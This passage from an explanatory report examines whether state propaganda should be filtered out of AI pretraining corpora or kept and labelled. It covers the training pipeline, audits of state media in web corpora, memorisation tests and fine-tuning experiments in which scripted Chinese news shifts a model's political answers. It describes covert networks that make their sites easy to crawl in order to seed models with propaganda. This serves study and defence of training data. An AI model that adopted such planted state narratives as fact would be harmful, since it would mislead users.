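# Should state propaganda be filtered out of AI pretraining data, or kept and labelled?

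## What state propaganda is, and where a training pipeline could act on it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it practises on trillions of words that its developer has collected, mostly from the public web. Governments also publish on the web. They run news agencies and broadcasters, they write articles that newspapers have to print, and some of them operate websites that hide who is behind them. Such text appears in the corpora (collections of documents) that developers use for training, and there is evidence that it changes what models write about those governments.

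A developer worried about state propaganda in training data can remove it before training, keep it with a label that names its source, or leave it as it is. Each option has drawbacks. A model trained without the Chinese government's account of its own political system will explain that account poorly to a student who asks. But if the account appears thousands of times in the training data with nothing to show whose it is, the model may repeat it as fact.

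### From web page to training text

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how many documents were left after each processing step. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the archive.

The first step is extraction, in which a program strips out the page's code, menus, headers and footers and keeps the main text. This usually removes clues to the publisher, such as a newspaper's masthead and "About us" link. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web corpora, compares five pipelines, and only one extracts metadata (information about the page rather than its text). A dateline inside the article ("Xinhua, Beijing") may survive. The web address often survives too, in a separate field of the dataset. *The World as Viewed by 136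 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used addresses to identify state media pages in FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl. But a model normally trains only on the text field, so a developer who uses this information to make a label still has to add the label to the text.

The Olmo developers next applied simple rules. They removed pages from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then removed documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. A blocklist is the easiest place to filter out state media, since banning another outlet only requires adding a line to a file.

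Deduplication then removes copies. Deleting exact copies cut the Olmo pool to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies, such as one article that several sites carry under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies, the developers kept the one the archive had crawled most recently. A last pass cut long passages that recur across documents. Other teams order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies first, going from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applied its blacklist of addresses.

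The order of blocklisting and deduplication can affect whether a state news agency's article is removed. Suppose the agency and thirty local papers all carry the same article. If the blocklist runs first, a ban on the agency's address removes one copy, and deduplication keeps one of the other thirty. If deduplication runs first, only one copy remains, and the ban removes it only if it is the agency's. Either way, the text will probably get through under a local paper's address. In FineWeb it may get through several times, because the dataset's makers deduplicated each snapshot of the archive separately, as Li and colleagues point out.

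A quality filter comes after this. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to score documents, using question-and-answer text and chat transcripts as examples of good text and a sample of web pages as examples of bad text. A second classifier sorted the pool into 24 topics, one of which is "Politics". Neither classifier measures who wrote a page or whether it is true. Some pipelines also have a step for content that the developer does not want for other reasons. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a model whose web data is English and Chinese, describes a filter that detects "policy-prohibited data". A filter for state propaganda would fit at the same step.

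Mixing determines how much of each topic goes in and how often good documents repeat. The Olmo developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on their benchmarks, and gave far more weight to science and software as a result. Within a topic, documents with higher quality scores repeat more often. In one example from the report, the worst 40% of documents are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times each. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

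Pretraining on that mix is the most expensive stage, and together with the shorter base-model stages that follow, it used over 90% of the computing power for Olmo 3. In post-training, the developer then teaches the model to answer questions and follow rules of conduct, using sample answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards. The developer can also teach the model to attribute claims at this stage ("according to the Chinese government"), but the model still needs to know what the Chinese government holds. Retrieval comes last and is separate from training. When a user asks something, the system searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This search can return documents the developer deleted from the corpus, because deleting them there doesn't remove them from the web.

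### Four kinds of state text

"State propaganda" runs together at least four things, and the pipeline's tools catch them unequally.

Some state media have editorial independence. Li and colleagues count as state media any outlet that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences, including both the BBC and the Russian broadcaster RT. The two differ in who decides the coverage. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, which rates outlets by degree of state control, also includes funding and board appointments among its criteria, but an outlet can be publicly funded and still have editors whom ministers cannot overrule. Removing the BBC from a corpus because the British state set it up would discard a lot of ordinary reporting.

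State-controlled media are outlets whose editorial line the government controls, such as RT or the Chinese news agency Xinhua. They publish openly under their own names, so a developer can easily find their content with a list of web addresses, at least on their own sites.

State-coordinated text is harder to identify because it also appears outside those sites. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department orders newspapers to run articles, or scripts, that the government has written. *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, distinguishes this from syndication, in which newspapers choose to run an agency's reports. Commercial papers carry scripts too, often nearly word for word. Chinese websites may republish news only from an official list, which had 1,456 sources in August 2025, according to the China Media Project (2025).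 A portal that wants a story about a party congress therefore has to copy it from an approved source, whatever its owner thinks of the party. The text doesn't always look like propaganda either, and one script in the Stanford brief is a factual-sounding report from 2012 on heavy rain and the relief effort.

Covert networks are groups of websites or accounts that spread a state's messages while hiding their connection to it. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French government agency VIGINUM, describes the standard example, a set of at least 193 sites that relay pro-Russian material in bulk and write nothing of their own. The network is now called Pravda, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that it still relays material from sanctioned Russian outlets. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2024), mainly distinguishes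 between channels that are open about their tie to a state and channels that are not. Its later report, EEAS (2026), warns that operators also flood the web with false information to "groom" language models. A blocklist helps against such a network only while someone keeps it up to date, because operators can register a new address for a few dollars.

The four overlap. The same Xinhua article can appear on Xinhua's own site, in a provincial paper and on a site that hides its owner, which is one reason to ask where the text came from as well as who runs the outlet. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the term "state-coordinated media", which covers news that a state has scripted or curated. The researchers say that this is broadly what scholars call propaganda, but that they avoid the word because people use it as a "political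 cudgel" against media they oppose. Several of them had used the phrase "scripted propaganda" a year earlier, in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The newer term is also more practical, because a developer can at least try to establish whether a government wrote an article, while whether the article counts as propaganda depends partly on who is judging it.

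### What a developer can do with it

There are three main options and two intermediate ones:

- remove the text (filtering);
- keep it and add a label that names the source;
- keep it unchanged;
- keep it but reduce its weight, so that the model meets it less often;
- keep it and add other sources on the same subject.

A little notation shows how they differ. Pretraining adjusts the model so as to make this sum as small as possible:

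Σ over documents *d* of *w*(*d*) × Σ over tokens *t* of −log *p*(*t* | earlier tokens of *d*)

A token is a word or part of a word, *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and *w*(*d*) is the number of times the document appears in the mix. Removing the document sets *w*(*d*) to zero, and reducing its weight makes *w*(*d*) smaller. Adding sources leaves the document's own term unchanged and adds new terms. A label changes what stands to the right of the bar, so that the model predicts each token from the label plus the earlier tokens. In theory, the model can then learn that certain phrases are likely after the words "Source: Xinhua" without learning that they are likely everywhere. Users do not put source labels in front of their questions, though, and only experiments can show whether what the model learns from labelled documents carries over to unlabelled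 questions.

The pipeline already gives every document a weight, anywhere from zero to seven in the Olmo example, on grounds unrelated to politics. A developer who leaves state media unchanged accepts whatever weight the quality score produces, so that choice is not entirely neutral.

At least one developer has filtered propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The team blocked the addresses of Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that the Latvian media regulator restricts. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted it into 200 topic clusters and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that Russian law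 punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian-language web presents one side of the question for reasons unrelated to what Russians think. They concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forums. A topic filter cannot distinguish a ministry's statement from a historian's blog or a conscript's complaint. The team did not test the model for political bias, so the effect of the removals on its answers is unknown.

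### Two tests of success

A sensible aim for a developer is a model that reports a government's position accurately, attributes it to that government, and does not present it as its own finding.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics, or that caricatures the official view, passes the second test but fails the first. A model that explains the official view correctly and names the government as its source, but then says the government is right on the basis of the government's own statements, passes the first but fails the second. A model can draw conclusions and still pass the second test, and it does not have to contradict governments routinely. If a state news agency reports that it rained heavily in May 2012 and weather records confirm this, the model may say that it rained.

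*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, similarly argues that citing a state-directed site during retrieval need not be a problem, as long as the answer names the source clearly, puts the claim in context and rebuts it where necessary.

### One article, followed through

A hypothetical article praises "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese Communist Party's term for China's political system. The Party claims that citizens take part all the time, through people's congresses and consultation, and that this makes the system more democratic than a choice between parties every few years. The Publicity Department sends the article out, Xinhua publishes it, a commercial paper in a provincial city prints it, and a web portal copies it from the paper. Later a user asks a model, "Is China a democracy?"

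A good answer to the question of whether China is a democracy might be: "China's government says it is. It calls its system whole-process people's democracy, meaning participation through people's congresses and consultation under the Communist Party's leadership. If democracy means that voters can replace their rulers in competitive elections, China is not a democracy, because no other party may compete for national power." This answer attributes the government's position to the government and bases its conclusion on a stated definition that the user can reject.

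Suppose first that the developer keeps the article unchanged. Extraction discards the masthead, deduplication happens to keep the portal's copy, and the model trains on the article's sentences exactly as it would on an encyclopedia's. The risk is that the model later answers, "Yes. China practises whole-process people's democracy, which ensures that the people run the country." That answer fails both tests, but it is not inevitable, because the corpus also holds other writing about China and post-training may correct the model.

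If the developer removes the article, the effect depends on the method. Blocking Xinhua's web address leaves the portal's copy in place and changes little. A filter that compares texts could catch every copy, but this creates the opposite risk, that the model doesn't learn the official position and answers, "No. China is a one-party state and does not claim to be a democracy." The second sentence is false because China does claim to be a democracy, so the answer fails the first test. A model could still learn the official position from scholars and foreign newspapers that quote it, and for a slogan this famous it probably would. For a minor doctrine of a small country, there may be no such sources.

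The label "Source: Xinhua" states a fact about the article, while "Chinese state propaganda" is a judgement that could teach the model to distrust the rainfall report as well. The portal's copy is again difficult, because a label based on the web address would name the portal, so the developer has to recognise the text to name its real origin. If the developer manages this and the model applies what it learned from the labels when it answers questions, it has what it needs for the good answer, which is the claim and the name of the body that makes it. If the model doesn't apply what it learned, it may still give the unattributed "yes".

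Reducing the article's weight limits its influence and means the developer doesn't have to choose between keeping and removing a doubtful document. It also reduces how much the model learns about the subject, so the model could repeat the slogan correctly but explain it wrongly. Adding sources, such as a comparative politics textbook, the Chinese constitution and essays by Chinese critics of the party, gives the model definitions to compare with the claim. This is easier in English than in Chinese, where censorship has removed much of what a developer would want to add. Translations could fill part of the gap.

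The user's system may also have a search tool, which may return the portal's copy of the article whatever the developer did to the pretraining data. The model then receives a web address with the article, which it didn't have in pretraining. But the address is the portal's, so an answer that cites it accurately would still attribute the party's position to a website that only copied it.

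## Audits of how much state media the training corpora contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the text they train on, so researchers audit open corpora that come from the same archive, Common Crawl. Some search a corpus for wording that a government wrote. Others count pages by the outlet's web address, which misses state-coordinated text on other sites.

### Searching for copied wording

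Waight and colleagues compared the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl, with two collections of state-coordinated text. The first contains 423,134 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some of the same researchers had earlier traced to government scripts. The second contains 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought and shows news from approved sources.

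Their program looked for shared sequences of five words. Two invented sentences show how the scoring works:

- The minister opened the new bridge on Monday and thanked the workers.
- Traffic was slow after the minister opened the new bridge on Monday.

Each sentence has twelve words and therefore eight overlapping five-word sequences. Four of these appear in both sentences, starting with "the minister opened the new". The score, called cosine similarity, runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If no sequence repeats within a text, it equals the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

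4 / √(8 × 8) = 0.5

The sentence "On Monday the minister opened a new bridge" reports the same event but scores 0 because it shares no five-word sequence with either of the others. The method therefore detects copied wording but misses paraphrases.

Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if they scored at least 0.2. A web page as long as the state article must share about a fifth of its sequences with that article to match. A page that contains the whole article matches even if it is 25 times as long, which is useful because archived pages often include advertisements and other stories. A newspaper story that quotes two sentences from a long script usually scores below 0.2.

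To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether the overlap came from copying. Among the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. "Copying" here includes cases where both texts drew on a third source, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that the web page copied the state article.

The program matched over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong or the National People's Congress, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated text is therefore a small share of the Chinese a model learns from in this corpus, but a larger share on the subjects where the government most wants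 to control the account.

The paper's 3.1 million matches are about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's address. This exaggerates the gap, because the state total includes copies on any site, while the Wikipedia total includes only pages from Wikipedia itself, and deduplication may have deleted some of those in favour of copies elsewhere. Waight and colleagues therefore also matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles, using the same cut-off. They found overlap in 0.13% of the corpus, which makes the state-coordinated total about 12 times as large. Many developers also add Wikipedia to their training data separately, so the ratio in the final training data may be lower still.

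### Where the matches sit

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news address, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The researchers treat 12.2% as a minimum because their list of 3,383 Chinese news sites is surely incomplete. But the ten addresses with the most matches suggest that a longer list would still miss many matched documents. They include those of the Communist Party's Beijing committee (4,059 matches), Xinhua (3,333) and the central government (2,167), along with those of a biotech company, a fiction-reading site and a machine manufacturer. All ten together supplied about 21,000 matches, under 1% of the total, so blocking them would hardly reduce the amount of state-coordinated text.

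Most of the matched pages are not reprints, either. The assistants also recorded whether each page had the same main subject as the script it matched. They most often found that the page had no main subject, usually because it combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think some matches occur because Common Crawl collects pages from outlets that have to carry scripts, but that more of them are probably due to official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering a particular site to use them. For example, a county office that announces a study session on the latest party congress will repeat long official formulas because such announcements are written that way.

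A filter that deletes every document above 0.2 would remove the county's notice, along with whatever else was on the page. A label such as "Source: Publicity Department" would be false for the notice as a whole, even if the department wrote some of its sentences. Removing or labelling only the matching passage would be more accurate, but the developer would have to store the position of each match.

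The 1.64% figure is also incomplete, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese government shapes the news. When the researchers compared a 5% sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts from the state broadcaster's evening news, they found higher match rates for every keyword. Some of the matching text is ordinary reporting, since Xinhua also covers topics such as football.

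### Counting pages by outlet

Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, which let them cover most of the world. They found 1,183 addresses for the outlets on State Media Monitor's list and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages). The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia (October 2026), has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

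Many of these are repeats, because deduplicating each snapshot separately lets the same article back in with every new crawl. Counting each URL only once reduces the total to 58 million, and almost all of the reduction is in English, which falls from 79 million to 21 million. The average English state media article therefore appears almost four times. A developer who uses the corpus unchanged gives these articles that much extra weight, although other pages that stay online are also repeated.

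State media make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in the English corpus, depending on the crawl. Li and colleagues note that it would be better to compare state media with news than with all web pages, which include shops and recipes, but they did not calculate that share. The share of all pages can be far higher in other languages. The table gives ten examples, and its last column shows how much of the state media comes from outlets that State Media Monitor rates as controlled, including private media that a government has captured.

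| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Controlled outlets' part of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
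| Hungarian | 50 million | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Most of the remaining Uyghur and Belarusian pages come from outlets without a rating.

The effect of removing state media depends on the language. Removing every state media page would barely shrink an English corpus, but a Uyghur corpus would lose more than a sixth of its text, and there is little other text to replace it. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the same rule would delete the work of an independent public broadcaster. Developers filtering multilingual data therefore need to decide language by language, and the case for keeping and labelling state media is probably strongest in the languages with the least text.

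In the Chinese row, state media supply 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, counted by address. That is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX by matching text. The ratio is rough because the corpora and definitions differ, but it fits with the finding that most matched pages were on neither a known news site nor a government one. Address counts also leave out text that governments publish themselves. Chinese government and court sites account for 1.65% of Chinese documents in CulturaX, almost the same as the match rate, but these are mostly different documents.

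### Why controlled outlets came to dominate

In mid-2013, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages, and independent public broadcasters supplied most of the rest. The controlled share rose to about 60% in late 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages held steady. It was about 70% at the end of 2023, around 80% through most of 2024, and 93% by mid-2025.

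Li and colleagues attribute this last climb mainly to independent publishers, which began blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from these publishers fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. For example, if a crawl had 60 pages from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones, losing 35 of the independent pages would raise the controlled share from 60% to 92%, even with no new pages from controlled outlets.

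State media fell from 0.36% of English pages in the corpus in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled share of state media shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, still well below their level in early 2017. Independent state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The 93% figure is correct, but it reflects the disappearance of independent broadcasters much more than an increase in propaganda.

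The measured amount of state media also depends on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 the monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58.3% of the 15.7 million American pages, or about 9.2 million, count as controlled. That is more than Russia's 8.3 million, and many of the American pages date from years when the monitor would have rated the agency as independent. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%. But a developer who blocked every controlled outlet on the current list would delete Voice of America's old reporting, and Al Jazeera's too.

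Publishers block crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that each named crawler may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but tests have found that the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites and found that 9.5% block Common Crawl. Of the 3,668 news outlets they checked against accuracy ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

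These percentages are for OpenAI's crawler, and a publisher may treat Common Crawl differently. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others. A large company can therefore pay for some of the journalism that is disappearing from open corpora, while a university or a small developer usually cannot. Blocking does seem to have affected the open corpora. Between FineWeb's first release of 2020 and one from 2025, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

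Blocking affects new crawls but not older snapshots. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text added to FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, before 2024 came from pages whose sites now block Common Crawl from crawling them. A developer who trains on every snapshot since 2013 still has the BBC's coverage of the 2014 annexation of Crimea, but much less independent reporting is available for events after 2024.

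A quality filter is unlikely to detect this change. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the classifier that had selected the educational subset on samples from each FineWeb release, the share of text that passed rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. A developer who worries about the balance of political news would have to measure it directly. Buying or requesting access to independent reporting might do more to restore that balance than deleting controlled outlets, because their share of the corpus barely grew.

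### Covert networks in the archive

Unlike independent publishers, operators of covert networks want their sites to be crawled and can design them for that purpose. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for several such networks in Common Crawl. The English site of the pro-Russian Pravda network has a robots.txt file that lets crawlers in and points them to a sitemap, a list of links to the site's pages. Common Crawl held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

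The number of Pravda pages in the archive has grown fast from almost nothing. For comparison, the figures from Li and colleagues imply that a single crawl from mid-2025 contributes roughly 350,000 pages from openly controlled outlets to FineWeb after filtering, whereas the Pravda pages have not yet been filtered. DFRLab concedes that 40,000 Pravda pages is tiny next to the billions of pages in the archive, but expects so much concentrated propaganda to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit did not test this forecast, because most Pravda articles are newer than the model the researchers used.

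Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish Chinese state media content while disguising its source. Common Crawl has indexed many of these sites, but researchers found no article text on the archived pages they checked. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. An audit that counted only addresses would have wrongly reported these pages as propaganda in the training data. The operators could easily make their articles readable to the crawler, so developers should not rely on the crawler missing them.

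### From the archive to the model

Even a page with readable text may be left out of a model's training data, because each developer filters the archive differently. One way to check whether a page was included is to give the model the beginning of the text and see whether it produces the rest.

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has not gone through post-training and continues whatever text it receives. Its training data ends in December 2023. The researchers entered the opening of a January 2023 RT article that repeated the false Russian story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

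The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, a site that belongs to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. The model did not reproduce the Glassbridge articles either, as expected, since those pages were empty. But it did reproduce press releases that Glassbridge sites had carried in plain, readable form, including one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

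Successful completions are stronger evidence than failures. If a model completes a long, specific passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, because guessing it would be close to impossible. But the model could have learned it from any copy. The CGTN press release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends releases to many sites, so completing it doesn't show that Meta trained on a Glassbridge page. A failure may mean that Meta filtered out the text, or only that the model was trained on it and did not memorise it. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a smaller open model, can repeat about 1% of its training data. Text in the archive is not guaranteed to be in the training data, as DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result, but this test cannot show that the Doppelgänger text was left out.

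### Half a phrase, and the rest from memory

Waight and colleagues ran a larger test on five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Models memorise text more often when it repeats, so they chose phrases that were common as well as distinctive. They used a statistical method to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best separated state-coordinated documents from the rest of the corpus, and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. One state phrase begins with "guided by Xi Jinping Thought" and continues with a list of party slogans. Many of the ordinary phrases are legal boilerplate, such as a notice that a website does not endorse the articles it reprints.

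Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and had to supply the other ten. The researchers compared the answer with the real ending by edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. For example, if both texts have 20 characters and the answer needs seven changes, the distance is 0.35 and the phrase counts as memorised.

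The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rate fell by about half. These percentages do not estimate how much state media the companies used, because the researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to remember.

An obvious objection is that slogans are predictable. Anyone who knows Chinese political language can finish some of them, much as an English speaker can finish "ladies and". To test this, the researchers looked up the ten-word openings in a sample of 9.5 million documents and recorded how each one continued. They then calculated the entropy of each opening:

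H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of cases in which the opening continues with the ending *x*. Entropy is zero when an opening always continues the same way, and rises as the endings become more varied. Only about 6% of the state openings had zero entropy, against 44% of the ordinary ones, and median entropy was much higher for the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often. The check required exact matches, so a change of one character counted as a different ending, but it still makes simple predictability an unlikely explanation.

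Even so, a model could pick up slogans from county notices without training on a scripted article, so the researchers also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The five models produced 50 completions that counted as memorised, from 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50 and Claude 3 Sonnet produced one. Only about one in 650 attempts succeeded, but the aim was to show that the training data contains such text, and a few clear cases are enough for that.

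Some of the recovered passages are dry. One reports that the central bank cut interest rates by a quarter of a point in May 2015, and another gives the dates of a public holiday. Removing all scripted text would remove facts like these along with the speeches, at least where no other source reports them.

In 2026 Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases, and models still complete state phrases more often than ordinary ones.

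Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The prompts for the newer models added an instruction to continue the text without comment, and the limit on answers rose from 64 tokens to 256. The original test compared only the beginning of the answer with the real ending, while the new one searches the whole answer for the stretch that fits best. Messing rescored the older answers in the same way, but longer answers still offer more stretches to search. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is safer, because both went through the same procedure.

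A high memorisation rate does not necessarily mean that a developer should remove state media rather than label it. A model that can recite the party's slogans may attribute them correctly or repeat them as its own view. A completion test cannot distinguish these cases, because it only measures whether the model can continue a text. To find out whether state media changes a model's answers, researchers have to train models on different amounts of it and compare their answers to the same questions.

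## Training experiments on whether state media changes a model's answers

The most direct test would be to train two large models from scratch on the same corpus, with state media removed for one of them, and ask both the same questions. Training many models this way costs too much, so researchers often use continued pretraining instead. They train an existing model further on the text they want to study and see how its answers change. Waight and colleagues did this with news scripted by the Chinese government.

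### One model, three kinds of Chinese text

The researchers chose Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its original training data included very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They trained three copies of it, each on a different collection:

- scripted news from 46 party and commercial newspapers;
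- non-scripted news from the same papers, which is still state-controlled;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, minus any that shared much wording with state-coordinated text.

Each news collection had 41,517 articles. The researchers matched every scripted article with a non-scripted one from the same year, of similar length and on the same broad topic. They matched the web pages on length only.

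Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing power they used a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights *W* alone and learns a small correction to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow table of numbers and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, but a correction of rank 32 (the width of *B* and the height of *A*) needs only 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000. The results barely changed when the researchers reduced the rank to 8, so they don't seem to depend on the rank.

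The researchers gave every saved version, and the original Llama 2, the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o chose whether the saved version's answer or the original model's answer reflected more positively on China. If the saved versions' extra training made no difference, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time.

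After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Non-scripted news and ordinary web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not simply become more positive about everything.

The table summarises two sets of answers, translated from Chinese, from the original model and from the three copies after all 64,000 examples.

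| Extra training | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes: "China is an autocratic country" | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No: "China is a democratic country" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Non-scripted news | No, its political system is "a hybrid" | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
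| Ordinary web pages | Yes: "China is an autocratic state" | Yes, under "a multi-party system" with free voting |

The model trained on scripted news states the government's position as fact, without attributing it. The 80% figure doesn't measure this directly, because an answer that attributed the claim to the government might also reflect more positively on China than one that omitted the claim.

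The figure also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose every answer became very slightly more favourable would score 100%. As a check, GPT-4o also rated each answer individually, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

### Why the comparison with non-scripted news matters

If Waight and colleagues had trained only on scripted news, the result could have had several explanations. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China on average than people who write in English, even without government direction. News may also describe institutions more respectfully than other text. The web pages help to separate the effect of the Chinese language from that of the scripts, and the matched articles help to separate out the effects of topic, year and length. Scripted news still had a larger effect than matched news from the same newspapers,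 which suggests that the scripting itself adds to the effect.

The match is approximate because the topics are as broad as "local politics". A scripted article about a speech by Xi Jinping could be paired with a non-scripted one about a city's budget.

Repetition may also explain part of the gap. The researchers removed duplicates from both news collections, but the scripted one still included the 6,499 widely printed articles from the memorisation test, which formed only 1,788 groups of related text. The model therefore probably read some scripts several times in slightly different versions. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a paper on misinformation in continued pretraining, compares the possible effect of such repetition to the "illusory truth effect" in psychology, in which people come to believe a statement because they have heard it often. If repetition causes much of the gap, stricter deduplication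 would do some of what a political filter is meant to do. But Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes official ideas easier for a model to pick up, and deduplication would not remove a slogan that appears in many otherwise different articles.

The ordinary web pages are the closest thing in this experiment to a filtered Chinese corpus, because the researchers had removed those that overlapped with state-coordinated text. The model trained on them still became more favourable to the government than the original model, and its description of Chinese elections was badly misleading. Filtering out scripted news would probably reduce the slant in a model's Chinese answers, but these results give little reason to expect the slant to disappear.

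### Other languages and a second model

The researchers also asked the model trained on scripted news the 144 questions in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore many tokens, with simplified Chinese. The effect was smaller in Korean and in Vietnamese, which has borrowed many Chinese words but spells them in Latin letters. Answers in English also shifted, so a developer who serves only English-speaking users can't entirely ignore the Chinese part of the corpus.

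Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer and smaller than Llama 2, gave the same overall pattern, including the spillover between languages. The finding is therefore not specific to Llama 2, though both models were made by Meta and are small by current standards.

### Does this carry over to a full training run?

Waight and colleagues present their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models. The experiment differs from a full training run in at least four ways.

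The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of each article because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news after everything else. Models tend to lose some of what they learned earlier as they train on new material (catastrophic forgetting). In a normal pretraining run, the state media would be scattered among other documents, and much of it would come early.

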